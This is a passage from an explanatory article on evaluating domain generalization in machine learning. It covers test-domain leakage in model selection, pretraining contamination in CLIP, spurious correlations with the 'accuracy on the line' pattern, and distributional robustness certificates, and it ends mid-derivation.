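ERM also beat the best results published by others on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On OfficeHome, for example, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning, and note that older methods might improve with the same changes.

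In the ColoredMNIST columns, IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points when models are tuned on the test domain but has no advantage under training-domain validation. The selection rule made little difference on most of the other datasets. ColoredMNIST and TerraIncognita account for most of ERM's 1.9-point average gain from oracle selection, and ColoredMNIST alone accounts for about four fifths of its loss under leave-one-domain-out validation. Training-domain validation may do well here because models that are more accurate on the source domains are often more accurate on the test domain too.

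### Selection since 2020

Some researchers still choose models on the test domain. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses this method, called oracle selection. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, mainly uses training-domain validation but also reports oracle results, with a warning that they leak information. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports oracle results in its main text, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain. Such a check is sensible, but it means the target domain is no longer unseen. Someone who has labelled target data can also train on them, so a fair comparison would include ERM with those examples added to its training set.

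Testing each network on several domains reduces the leak, because one choice of settings is unlikely to suit all of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this on NICO++, a set of photos whose domains are backgrounds such as grass or water. They trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the two groups. In one direction, oracle selection added 1.26 points when settings were chosen for a single test domain and 0.72 when they were chosen for all three. In the other direction, it added 0.49 and 0.10. They also point out that information can leak if researchers narrow the range of settings they search after seeing test results.

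The selection rule can also be fitted to a benchmark. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, kept the design of a rule separate from its test. Zaveri used the test-domain accuracy of 64 settings, for every choice of test domain in VLCS and OfficeHome, to design the rule. The rule shortlists the 16 settings that score best under training-domain validation. For each one, it subtracts the standard deviation between domains from the average accuracy on left-out source domains, then picks the setting with the highest result.

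Zaveri then fixed the rule and tested it on 14 domains from two other datasets. Compared with plain training-domain validation, the rule gained 0.097 points on average (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960) but did worse on nine of the 14 domains. These results are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. One of the datasets has only three source domains, which gives a rule that compares source domains little information to use.

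### A DomainBed for video, sound and text

By 2026, researchers had proposed many specialised methods for models that combine several kinds of input, but tested them in different ways. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, built MMDG-Bench to compare them on equal terms. It covers six datasets and three tasks: recognising actions in video, diagnosing faults in motors, and judging sentiment from video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of source and test domains, using ERM and eight specialised methods. For each method on each dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among these by training-domain validation.

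The table gives average accuracies after training on several source domains. HAC shows humans, animals and cartoon figures performing seven actions, and EPIC-Kitchens shows people working in three kitchens, filmed from their own viewpoint. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on the test domain itself, as a rough upper limit.

| Dataset | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
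|---|---|---|---|
| HAC (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| EPIC-Kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods give only marginal gains over ERM, that none is best everywhere, and that the problem is far from solved. The last two conclusions are well supported. On HAC, even the best method is almost 22 points below the ceiling. MBCD, which scored highest on EPIC-Kitchens in the table, came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM. The third column also makes the methods look better than they are, because the winner for each dataset was chosen after seeing the test results, which is a form of oracle selection.

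Some of the improvements are larger than "marginal" suggests. One method, MOOSA, gives the network extra tasks during training, such as predicting one kind of input from another. Its average accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than ERM's in all ten combinations of dataset and input types tested with several source domains. ERM is still a strong baseline six years after DomainBed, but at least one method beats it fairly consistently on these datasets.

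### What the network saw before training

Except for those used on the two digit datasets, the DomainBed networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. So when an experimenter holds out the photos in PACS, the network has already learned from many labelled photos.

To see how much this matters, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using ImageNet weights. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the whole network on the source domains. *Linear probing* freezes the network and trains only its last layer, so it depends much more on what the network learned from ImageNet. On PACS photos, linear probing scored 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%, so adjusting the rest of the network on paintings, cartoons and sketches did not improve accuracy. On sketches, which look least like ImageNet, linear probing scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. On OfficeHome, linear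 probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%.

Fine-tuning can also perform worse than linear probing because it damages useful features, so these results do not prove that the test domains had leaked. But the advantage of linear probing mostly grew with a domain's similarity to ImageNet, as one would expect from a leak. That advantage disappeared when Yu and colleagues used weights from *self-supervised* training, which learns from images without their labels. They recommend such weights for benchmarks, or training from scratch where a dataset is large enough. Self-supervised weights reduce the leak but do not remove it, because the network has still been trained on photos.

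They then ranked ten methods again with self-supervised weights and, where the datasets allowed it, two test domains at a time. With one set of weights, RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth and SagNet from fourth to ninth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over training, stayed first. The order from fifth to tenth means little, because those methods were within one point of each other.

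The new rankings also agreed better with rankings from training without pretraining. The rank correlations were 0.58 and 0.60 for two sets of self-supervised weights, against 0.26 for the usual ImageNet weights. With only ten methods, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ clearly from zero, so this is weak evidence.

### Removing the drawings from a web-sized dataset

The problem is larger for networks trained on images from the web. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned from captioned images to give an image and its caption similar features. It can classify an image without further training by finding the class name whose features are most similar to the image's, which is called *zero-shot* classification. CLIP did far better on sketches and paintings than earlier networks trained on ImageNet, and many researchers took this as evidence that it generalises to new domains.

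Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how much of this success came from sketches and paintings in the training data. They used LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates. They sorted 19,000 of these by hand into natural images, *renditions* (mostly drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) and ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and made each one strict enough that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation sample were correctly classified. From the whole collection, the classifiers picked out 57 million natural images, which the researchers named LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. At least 8% of the web images were therefore renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

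They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They tested the models on standard datasets of natural images and renditions, after removing images that belonged in the other category.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

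Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. Putting renditions back restored the lost accuracy, so their absence caused the drop, rather than some other difference between LAION-Natural and the random sample. The 17.8% may still be too high, because LAION-Natural could contain almost three million images that are at least partly renditions. On a separate test sample, only 95% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were in fact natural.

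The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger sets, though CLIP is usually trained on 400 million images or more. They also trained models on renditions alone and on mixtures of renditions and natural images. Natural images helped somewhat with renditions, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of natural images.

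An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so a network trained without a particular sketch of a dog may still have been trained on millions of other drawings.

### How much CLIP generalises to a style it has not seen

A controlled experiment suggests that some real generalisation takes place. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on captioned photos plus chosen styles and classes from DomainNet, and always tested on the same classes. When the training images were almost all natural, accuracy on sketches was 19.5%. Adding clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%. Accuracy reached 44.3% when the training data also included sketches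 of the tested classes, so the other styles closed a little over two fifths of the gap. For clipart, accuracy was 27.4% without any clipart in training and 36.6% with clipart of the tested classes.

Whether a model has "seen" a domain can depend on the class, and seeing part of a domain did not always help with the rest. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some DomainNet classes and tested on sketches of others, accuracy fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that CLIP had learned the shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. To check, they instead added sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. The effect was extreme for quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles, where a model trained on doodles of some classes was right 50.7% of the time on those classes and 1.7% of the time on the rest.

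### Does pretraining explain good benchmark scores?

The best recent scores on DomainBed's datasets come from methods that start with CLIP and fine-tune it on the source domains. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested whether the fine-tuning teaches anything new. For each test image $x$ with correct label $y$, they computed an alignment score before fine-tuning,

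$$a(x,y)=\frac{\langle u(x),\,t(y)\rangle}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert t(y)\rVert},$$

where $u(x)$ is CLIP's feature vector for the image and $t(y)$ its feature vector for the name of the class. A high score means that CLIP already connected the image with the right word. They dropped images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often had the answer written in them. They divided the rest at 0.21.

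On well-aligned images, the best single method, CLIPood, averaged 84.7% over five datasets. It averaged 57.1% on poorly aligned images and 78.1% on the undivided datasets. Networks that had also trained on the test domains scored 91.0%, 75.8% and 86.8%. CLIPood was thus about 6 points below this ceiling on well-aligned images and about 19 points below it on poorly aligned ones. Fine-tuning still helped on the poorly aligned images, where CLIP without it scored only 48.1%.

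Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the score does not show what was in the pretraining data. An image can have a low score because the object is small or the scene is cluttered. The ceiling also drops by 15 points between the groups, so part of CLIPood's 28-point drop comes from harder images. Teterwak and colleagues also searched CLIP's training data for the closest match to each test image, and found that the match's similarity to the test image predicted accuracy only weakly. Having similar images in the pretraining data seems to help less than having learned to name them correctly.

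Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset by how unfamiliar its images and class names were compared with ImageNet. The fine-tuned model did worse on more unfamiliar datasets, with a correlation of −0.76 between unfamiliarity and performance. Class names account for most of this, since the correlation was −0.61 for class names alone and −0.10 for images alone. The decline therefore reflects unfamiliar classes at least as much as unfamiliar kinds of image.

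They also tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet. They trained it until a classifier could not easily tell its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while also training it on about 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. The middle column below shows the effect of training on the captioned images alone.

| Test images | Original CLIP | Ordinary training only | With forgetting |
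|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| Clipart | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Quickdraw | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of 33 datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Forgetting lowered accuracy by 12 points on sketches and 14 on clipart. It also lowered accuracy by 3 points on ImageNet and 4 on the 33 datasets, none of which it was meant to erase. The model still classifies 45.5% of sketches correctly, so it has clearly not forgotten them. Son and colleagues describe the method as an approximation, used because retraining CLIP without the unwanted domains would cost too much. The LAION-Natural experiment did retrain CLIP, so it is better evidence of what happens when a style is missing.

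### Newer data from a familiar domain

A model cannot have memorised test data created after its release, but the data may still come from a familiar domain. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used such data, from 2026, to compare six pretrained models with seven others at forecasting time series such as hourly electricity use. The pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. A simple classical method ranked first on electricity, and on exchange rates no method was clearly better than repeating past values.

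The largest gain, a 28% lower error than the best classical method, was on weekly page views of Wikipedia articles. Page views also made up most of the pretraining data for one family of models, TimesFM. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of a rival family on Wikipedia series, compared with 0.09 places on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the larger lead on Wikipedia. But this is only one domain, and the two families may differ in other ways that affect how well they forecast page views.

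### Does it matter why the model works?

A practitioner may reply that if a model classifies sketches well, its user has no reason to care whether it generalised from photos or learned from millions of sketches. Yu and colleagues agree for users who only want good performance, and advise them to use the strongest pretrained weights available.

The reply holds when the deployment domain was also in the pretraining data and the model learned to label it correctly. HAC is probably such a case, because its domains differ mainly in visual style and the web has many pictures of people, animals and cartoons. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a large version of CLIP scored 91.1% with no training on HAC. That is 20 points above the best specialised method and close to the score of the network trained on the test domain.

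On EPIC-Kitchens, the same CLIP model scored 33.0%, against 59.8% for ERM. The best general-purpose model tested there, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, reached only 39.7%. Someone who had chosen CLIP for its results on cartoons would have been badly misled about its performance on kitchen footage filmed from the cook's viewpoint. A hospital that changes its stain next year would be in a similar position, since no existing collection can contain those slides.

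Users often cannot check whether a test domain was in the pretraining data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that developers of forecasting models tend to describe their pretraining data only in summary. Web collections are too large to sort by hand. If a pretrained model scores highly on PACS sketches, that is good evidence that it will do well on other sketches, and perhaps on other styles that are common on the web. It is much weaker evidence that the model will do well on a domain that its pretraining data lacked.

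## Do the test domains contain the shifts that break models?

A test domain can be new to a model and still be too easy, because the shortcuts the model learned in training may also work there. Such a shortcut relies on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that helps in the source domains but fails in others. Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo gives an example in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays, but many of the positive X-rays also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can do well on such data and still miss undiagnosed patients. If the test hospital also X-rays most collapsed-lung patients after treatment, the benchmark won't reveal the problem.

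### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data too, which seemed to make this worry less pressing. The pattern held for a wide range of models on variants of two standard image collections, on satellite images, on camera-trap photos and on a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose.

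The name comes from a plot in which each model is a point. If $A_{\text{source}}$ is a model's accuracy on held-back source data and $A_{\text{test}}$ its accuracy in the test domain, the points lie close to

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{source}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{test}}),\qquad a>0.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%.

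Many researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If such correlations were common, models that exploited them would do better on the source domains and worse on the test domain, so the line would slope downwards.

### An example with shape and colour

Suppose an object's shape predicts its label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, and its colour does so 90% of the time in the source domains. Their errors are independent. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate model for the source domains ignores shape.

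Now compare models that follow colour on a random share $w$ of images and shape on the rest. Their accuracy on the source domains is $0.75+0.15w$. If colour is right with probability $q$ in the test domain, their accuracy there is $0.75+(q-0.75)w$. Eliminating $w$ gives

$$A_{\text{test}}=0.75+\frac{q-0.75}{0.15}\,\big(A_{\text{source}}-0.75\big).$$

If colour is still right 85% of the time in the test domain, the line slopes upwards. The colour-only model scores 85% and the shape-only model scores 75%, so a benchmark with this test domain ranks the shortcut higher. If colour is right only 10% of the time, test accuracy falls by 4.3 points for each point gained on the source domains. The colour-only model then scores 10%, while the shape-only model still scores 75%.

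The slope changes sign at $q=75\%$, where colour becomes less reliable than shape. A test domain can therefore expose the shortcut without reversing it. At $q=60\%$, for example, colour still predicts the label to some extent, but the shape model is more accurate. A change from 90% to 80% is also a real conditional shift, but the colour model remains more accurate.

### The argument that benchmarks are misspecified

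In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks have test domains of the first kind, where shortcuts still help. They call such a benchmark *misspecified* for testing robustness to spurious correlations, because a model that uses every correlation in its training data does well on it. They also derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), for a shift to reveal this, the spurious correlation must either reverse in the test domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the example, this means that $q$ must fall below 75%.

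Salaudeen and colleagues also show that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so they treat its presence as a warning sign. They audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, among others, and found the pattern in most of them. Only a few were well specified. ColoredMNIST meets the condition by construction if the test domain is the one where the link between colour and label reverses.

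*OoD-Bench* (2022) separates *diversity shift*, in which new kinds of input appear, from *correlation shift*, in which a feature's link to the label changes. It observes that much of the earlier research used datasets dominated by diversity shift. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite dataset in WILDS has different class proportions in Africa than elsewhere, which could teach a model a shortcut. But the dataset's test images differ from its training images in being several years newer, and the link between region and label does not reverse between the two sets.

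If this diagnosis is right, methods designed to ignore spurious correlations should beat ERM when the test domain reverses those correlations. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests this on three text datasets, with three ways of planting a shortcut. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations when the shortcut was inverted, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data. An earlier study, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), found smaller benefits. Specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the planted correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than ERM did on data without a planted correlation. DomainBed's lack of reversals may therefore explain part of ERM's strength there, though probably not all of it.

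One weakness of using accuracy on the line as a test is that the slope also depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model in the example follows colour on a fifth of the images it doesn't guess on, and colour is right 10% of the time in the test domain. A model that never guesses scores 78% on the source domains and 62% on the test domain. One that guesses on half of the images scores 64% and 56%. The first model does better on both, so the line slopes upwards, even though following colour lowers that model's test accuracy by 13 points. The line can only slope downwards if the models differ enough in how much they rely on the shortcut. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found downward slopes on several real datasets, using a more varied selection of models than earlier studies had.

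The design advice is to prefer benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line, and to look for *natural interventions*, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change how the data arise. Stanford HAI adds two recommendations from the research: to avoid averaging results across datasets, which can hide important differences, and to reconsider selection rules that reward the shortcut. A benchmark built this way is better at exposing shortcuts, but its average score no longer estimates average performance over a population of domains, because its designers selected for domains where models fail.

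### Changing one domain in ColoredMNIST

The available domains also affect what a model learns. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, tested this on ColoredMNIST, where a digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. In the standard version's three domains, colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When they held out the 10% domain and selected the model without using it, ERM scored 10.0% on it, the same as a model that uses only colour would.

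They then added a fourth domain, in which colour agreed with the label either 70% or 20% of the time. The table shows accuracy on the 10% domain after training on all the others. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the source domain where it is highest. TCRI, their own method, learns two sets of features that must be independent within each class, and uses only the set whose relationship to the label is the same in every source domain.

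| Colour agreement in the source domains | Average agreement | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | TCRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 26.0% | 56.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 71.4% | 65.4% |

The second column explains most of ERM's results. In the first two rows, colour predicts the label better than shape does across the pooled training data, so ERM learns colour. In the last row, shape predicts it better, and ERM's accuracy is double that in the first row. Adding a domain in which colour had its usual relationship to the label did not help ERM. GroupDRO came close to the 75% limit once one source domain contained a reversal.

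All the scores in the table rely on oracle selection. This probably explains how ERM got above 10% in the first two rows, and it makes the fall from 26.5% to 16.3% weak evidence that the added domain did harm. The rise to 52.6% is much larger and has a clear cause.

ERM's average over all the held-out domains hides this difference. The average was 59% with the 70% domain added and 61% with the 20% domain added, but the worst result was 16.3% and 52.6% respectively.

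Salaudeen and Koyejo also built a harder benchmark by rearranging ordinary PACS images. The task is to separate dogs, guitars, houses and people from elephants, giraffes and horses. One domain has cartoons of the first group and paintings of the second, another swaps the styles, and the third has photos of both groups. ERM scored 97.6% on the photos but only 31.2% and 42.8% on the other two domains, below the 50% expected from guessing. It does far better on the cartoons and paintings of the usual PACS benchmark, even though it has to choose between seven classes there.

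One version of TCRI scored between 62% and 65% on all three domains. Its worst-case score is much better, but its score on photos is more than 30 points lower. A model that gives nearly every image the same answer could also produce scores this close together, with almost no variation between runs.

### Finding the bad examples inside a good average

A test domain can also contain both examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding the examples where the shortcut fails.

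They first train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same source domains, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings. For each model $i$ they record its accuracy on held-back source data and whether it classifies each test example $j$ correctly, with $Z_{ij}=1$ if it does and 0 if not. Each test example gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, so that model $i$'s accuracy on the weighted selection is

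$$A_i(s)=\frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The method then adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(A_{\text{source}},A(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where the correlation is taken across models after the $\Phi^{-1}$ transformation. The second term keeps the size of the selection close to a chosen number $S$. A random 60% of the models guide the search, 20% help to choose between runs, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

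For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, which makes it less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| Test domain | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
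| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour data, fourth hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour data, fifth hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| TerraIncognita, one location | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

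All seven test domains show accuracy on the line when every example is included, and random subsets usually do too. But models that did better on the source domains tended to do worse on the selected subsets. This reversal is strongest for the X-rays, where the correlation reaches −0.99 on both measures in a subset of 30,000.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This holds for the X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive for the fifth hospital and the sketches. The reversals in those two domains seem to depend on a minority of models with extreme accuracies. For PACS, they warn that the selected set may not be informative.

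### What does a search for bad subsets prove?

A search through thousands of examples for ones that good models get wrong will find some. But the reversal is not just an accident of the models used to find it, because the final correlations come from models that played no part in the search. For the X-rays, it also appeared, though more weakly, when the two groups of models had entirely different architectures. However, the researchers did not hold back any test examples, so the results do not show that a similar subset would turn up among new patients.

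The size of a subset can also mislead, because adding examples on which all models do equally well doesn't change the correlation. Suppose that on 1,000 examples, accuracy falls from 60% to 40% as models improve on the source domains. After adding 9,000 examples that every model gets right, accuracy falls only from 96% to 94%, but the order of the models is still reversed. Adding such examples therefore helps a search that has to reach a large size. The reversal behind the 77% in the table could come from a much smaller number of X-rays, so the figure does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

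Wrong labels could produce a reversal without any shortcut. In a yes-or-no task, a model that is right about 95% of patients matches a wrong label only 5% of the time, while a model that is right about 80% matches it 20% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation by showing that the most misclassified examples usually have a correlation near zero. But when almost every model fails on an example, there is little variation to correlate, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

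Their experiment with vision-language models is more convincing. These models classified the images without further training on the source domains, and on five datasets their accuracies on the source data and on the selected subsets correlated at 0.62 or more. If wrong labels caused the reversal, they should have penalised the better vision-language models too, so the reversal seems to come from what models learn on the source domains. The researchers caution that this result does not show that vision-language models are robust, because the models may have been trained on these public datasets.

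Some evidence also suggests that the subsets are meaningful. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung. One label for such conditions applied to 68% of a selected subset and 61% of the full test set, a modest difference. For the photo datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the answers were inconsistent. For VLCS, a collection of everyday photos, they included "x-ray or radiographic".

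Choosing the test images whose features were furthest from the training images' features often gave positive correlations. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to where shortcuts fail. This is also a concern for certificates, which sort shifts by distance.

### If harmful reversals are rare

Not everyone wants reversals in a benchmark. *NICO++* (2023), which introduced the dataset of photos with different backgrounds, presents its low conditional shift and high covariate shift as strengths. This is reasonable because if two hospitals give the same slide different labels, no single model can match both, so the results are weak evidence of which training method is better. The shape-and-colour example does not have this problem, because a model that uses shape does equally well everywhere.

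A stronger objection is that a correlation which holds in nearly every domain is worth using. In the example, suppose that colour is right 85% of the time in most new domains and 10% of the time in the rest. The colour model gains 10 points over the shape model in an ordinary domain and loses 65 in a reversed one. Its average is higher as long as fewer than

$$\frac{10}{10+65}\approx 13\%$$

of domains are reversed. For a user who cares about average performance, a benchmark without reversals would then pick the right model. Stanford HAI accepts that benchmarks work well most of the time, and Salaudeen and Koyejo advise using their method only where robustness is critical and the new domain may differ a lot from the sources.

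The same calculation for IRM on text gives a break-even share of about 4% to 63%, depending on which loss on familiar data is paired with which gain under inversion. The choice of model also depends on whether the target is the average or a high quantile of error. If 8% of domains are reversed, the colour model has the better average, but its 95% quantile of error is 90%, compared with 25% for the shape model.

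Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a good average score can hide harm to particular groups. If a link between occupation and gender is common everywhere, it will appear in both training and test data. A model that relies on it will score well, even though it fails people who don't fit the pattern.

The case for ignoring reversals also depends on knowing that they are rare, and a small benchmark cannot show that. If one domain in ten is reversed, a benchmark of four randomly chosen domains has a 66% chance of including no reversed ones. Deliberately adding a reversed domain shows how much worse a model would perform on it, but not how often such domains occur.

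## What does a certificate promise, and how is it computed?

A certificate bounds a model's expected loss for every distribution in a divergence ball. To state this promise precisely, let $P$ be the reference distribution at the centre of the ball, let $D$ measure the distance between distributions, and let $\rho$ be the radius. The certificate is then a number $C(\rho,P)$ together with a proof that

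$$\mathbb E_{Z\sim Q}[\ell(Z)]\le C(\rho,P)\qquad\text{for every } Q \text{ with } D(P,Q)\le\rho,$$

where $Z=(X,Y)$ is an input with its label and $\ell(Z)$ is the model's loss on it.

The proof doesn't assume that $Q$ comes from a population of domains, so a certificate needs many examples from $P$ but not many domains.

### Certificates for single inputs

Most work on certified robustness makes a narrower promise. It deals with *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a certificate as a radius around one input within which the prediction cannot change. Suppose that a classifier's highest score for an input exceeds the next highest by a margin $m$. If moving the input by a distance $d$ can move the vector of scores by at most $Ld$, the prediction is stable within a radius of

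$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ allows for the winning score falling while its rival rises. With $m=3$ and $L=1$ the radius is about 2.1.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model can mistake a tumour for healthy tissue and the certificate for that prediction can still be valid. Brau and colleagues therefore measure the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius.

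That share is a lower limit on accuracy when every input moves by no more than the radius. A change of hospital rarely meets that condition, since it may leave most patches almost unchanged but alter a few beyond recognition. A certificate over distributions assumes a limit only on the average movement, so it also covers uneven changes.

### Distance as the cost of moving mass

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into another. Suppose that patches differ only in how dark their stain is, and that the cost of a move is the squared change in darkness. At one hospital, half the patches have darkness 0 and half have darkness 2, while at another, half have 1 and half have 3. Moving the 0s to 1 and the 2s to 3 has an average cost of 1, while moving the 2s to 1 and the 0s to 3 has an average cost of 5. The distance is the smaller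 value, 1.

In general,

$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\big[d(Z,Z')^2\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over *transport plans*, the joint distributions that pair examples from $P$ with examples from $Q$. A related distance, $W_1$, averages the distance itself instead of its square, and $W_\infty$ takes the largest distance that any mass has to travel. The choice matters when a shift is uneven. If the best plan moves all the mass by 0.1, all three distances are 0.1. If it moves 1% of the mass by 10, $W_1$ is still 0.1, but $W_2$ is 1 and $W_\infty$ is 10.

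A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with inputs that never occur under $P$, such as a shade of purple that no training hospital produces. Some other distances, including the Hellinger distance, reach their maximum whenever two distributions have no inputs in common.

Most Wasserstein certificates for classifiers allow probability mass to move between inputs but not between labels. The ball therefore contains only distributions with the same class proportions as $P$, which rules out label shift. It can still include conditional shift. For example, if tumour patches move to a region of input space where healthy patches used to be, the relation between input and label changes in that region.

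The ball can therefore include the reversals that most benchmarks lack. In the earlier example, an object's colour agrees with its label 90% of the time in the source domains and 10% of the time in a reversed one. Recolouring 80% of the images turns one into the other. If each recolouring has a squared cost of $c$, the ball contains the reversed domain when $\rho^2\ge 0.8c$. Any valid certificate for a model that follows colour must then give an error bound of at least 90%, even if no one has collected a reversed domain.

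### From all distributions to one point at a time

Checking every $Q$ in the ball is impossible, but *duality* replaces that search with a separate search around each example. For a price $\gamma\ge0$, define

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,d(z,z_0)^2\big\}.$$

An adversary may move the example $z_0$ anywhere, with a penalty of $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved. $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is the highest value of the loss minus this penalty that the adversary can reach.

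Now take any $Q$ in the ball and a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ whose average squared distance is at most $\rho^2$. If the plan moves $z_0$ to $z$, the definition gives

$$\ell(z)\le\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma\,d(z,z_0)^2.$$

Averaging both sides over the plan gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(Z)]\le\gamma\rho^2+\mathbb E_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)].$$

The right-hand side doesn't involve $Q$, so it bounds the loss for the whole ball. It holds at every price, so one can use the price that makes it smallest. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give a proof that for continuous losses and costs nothing is lost in this step:

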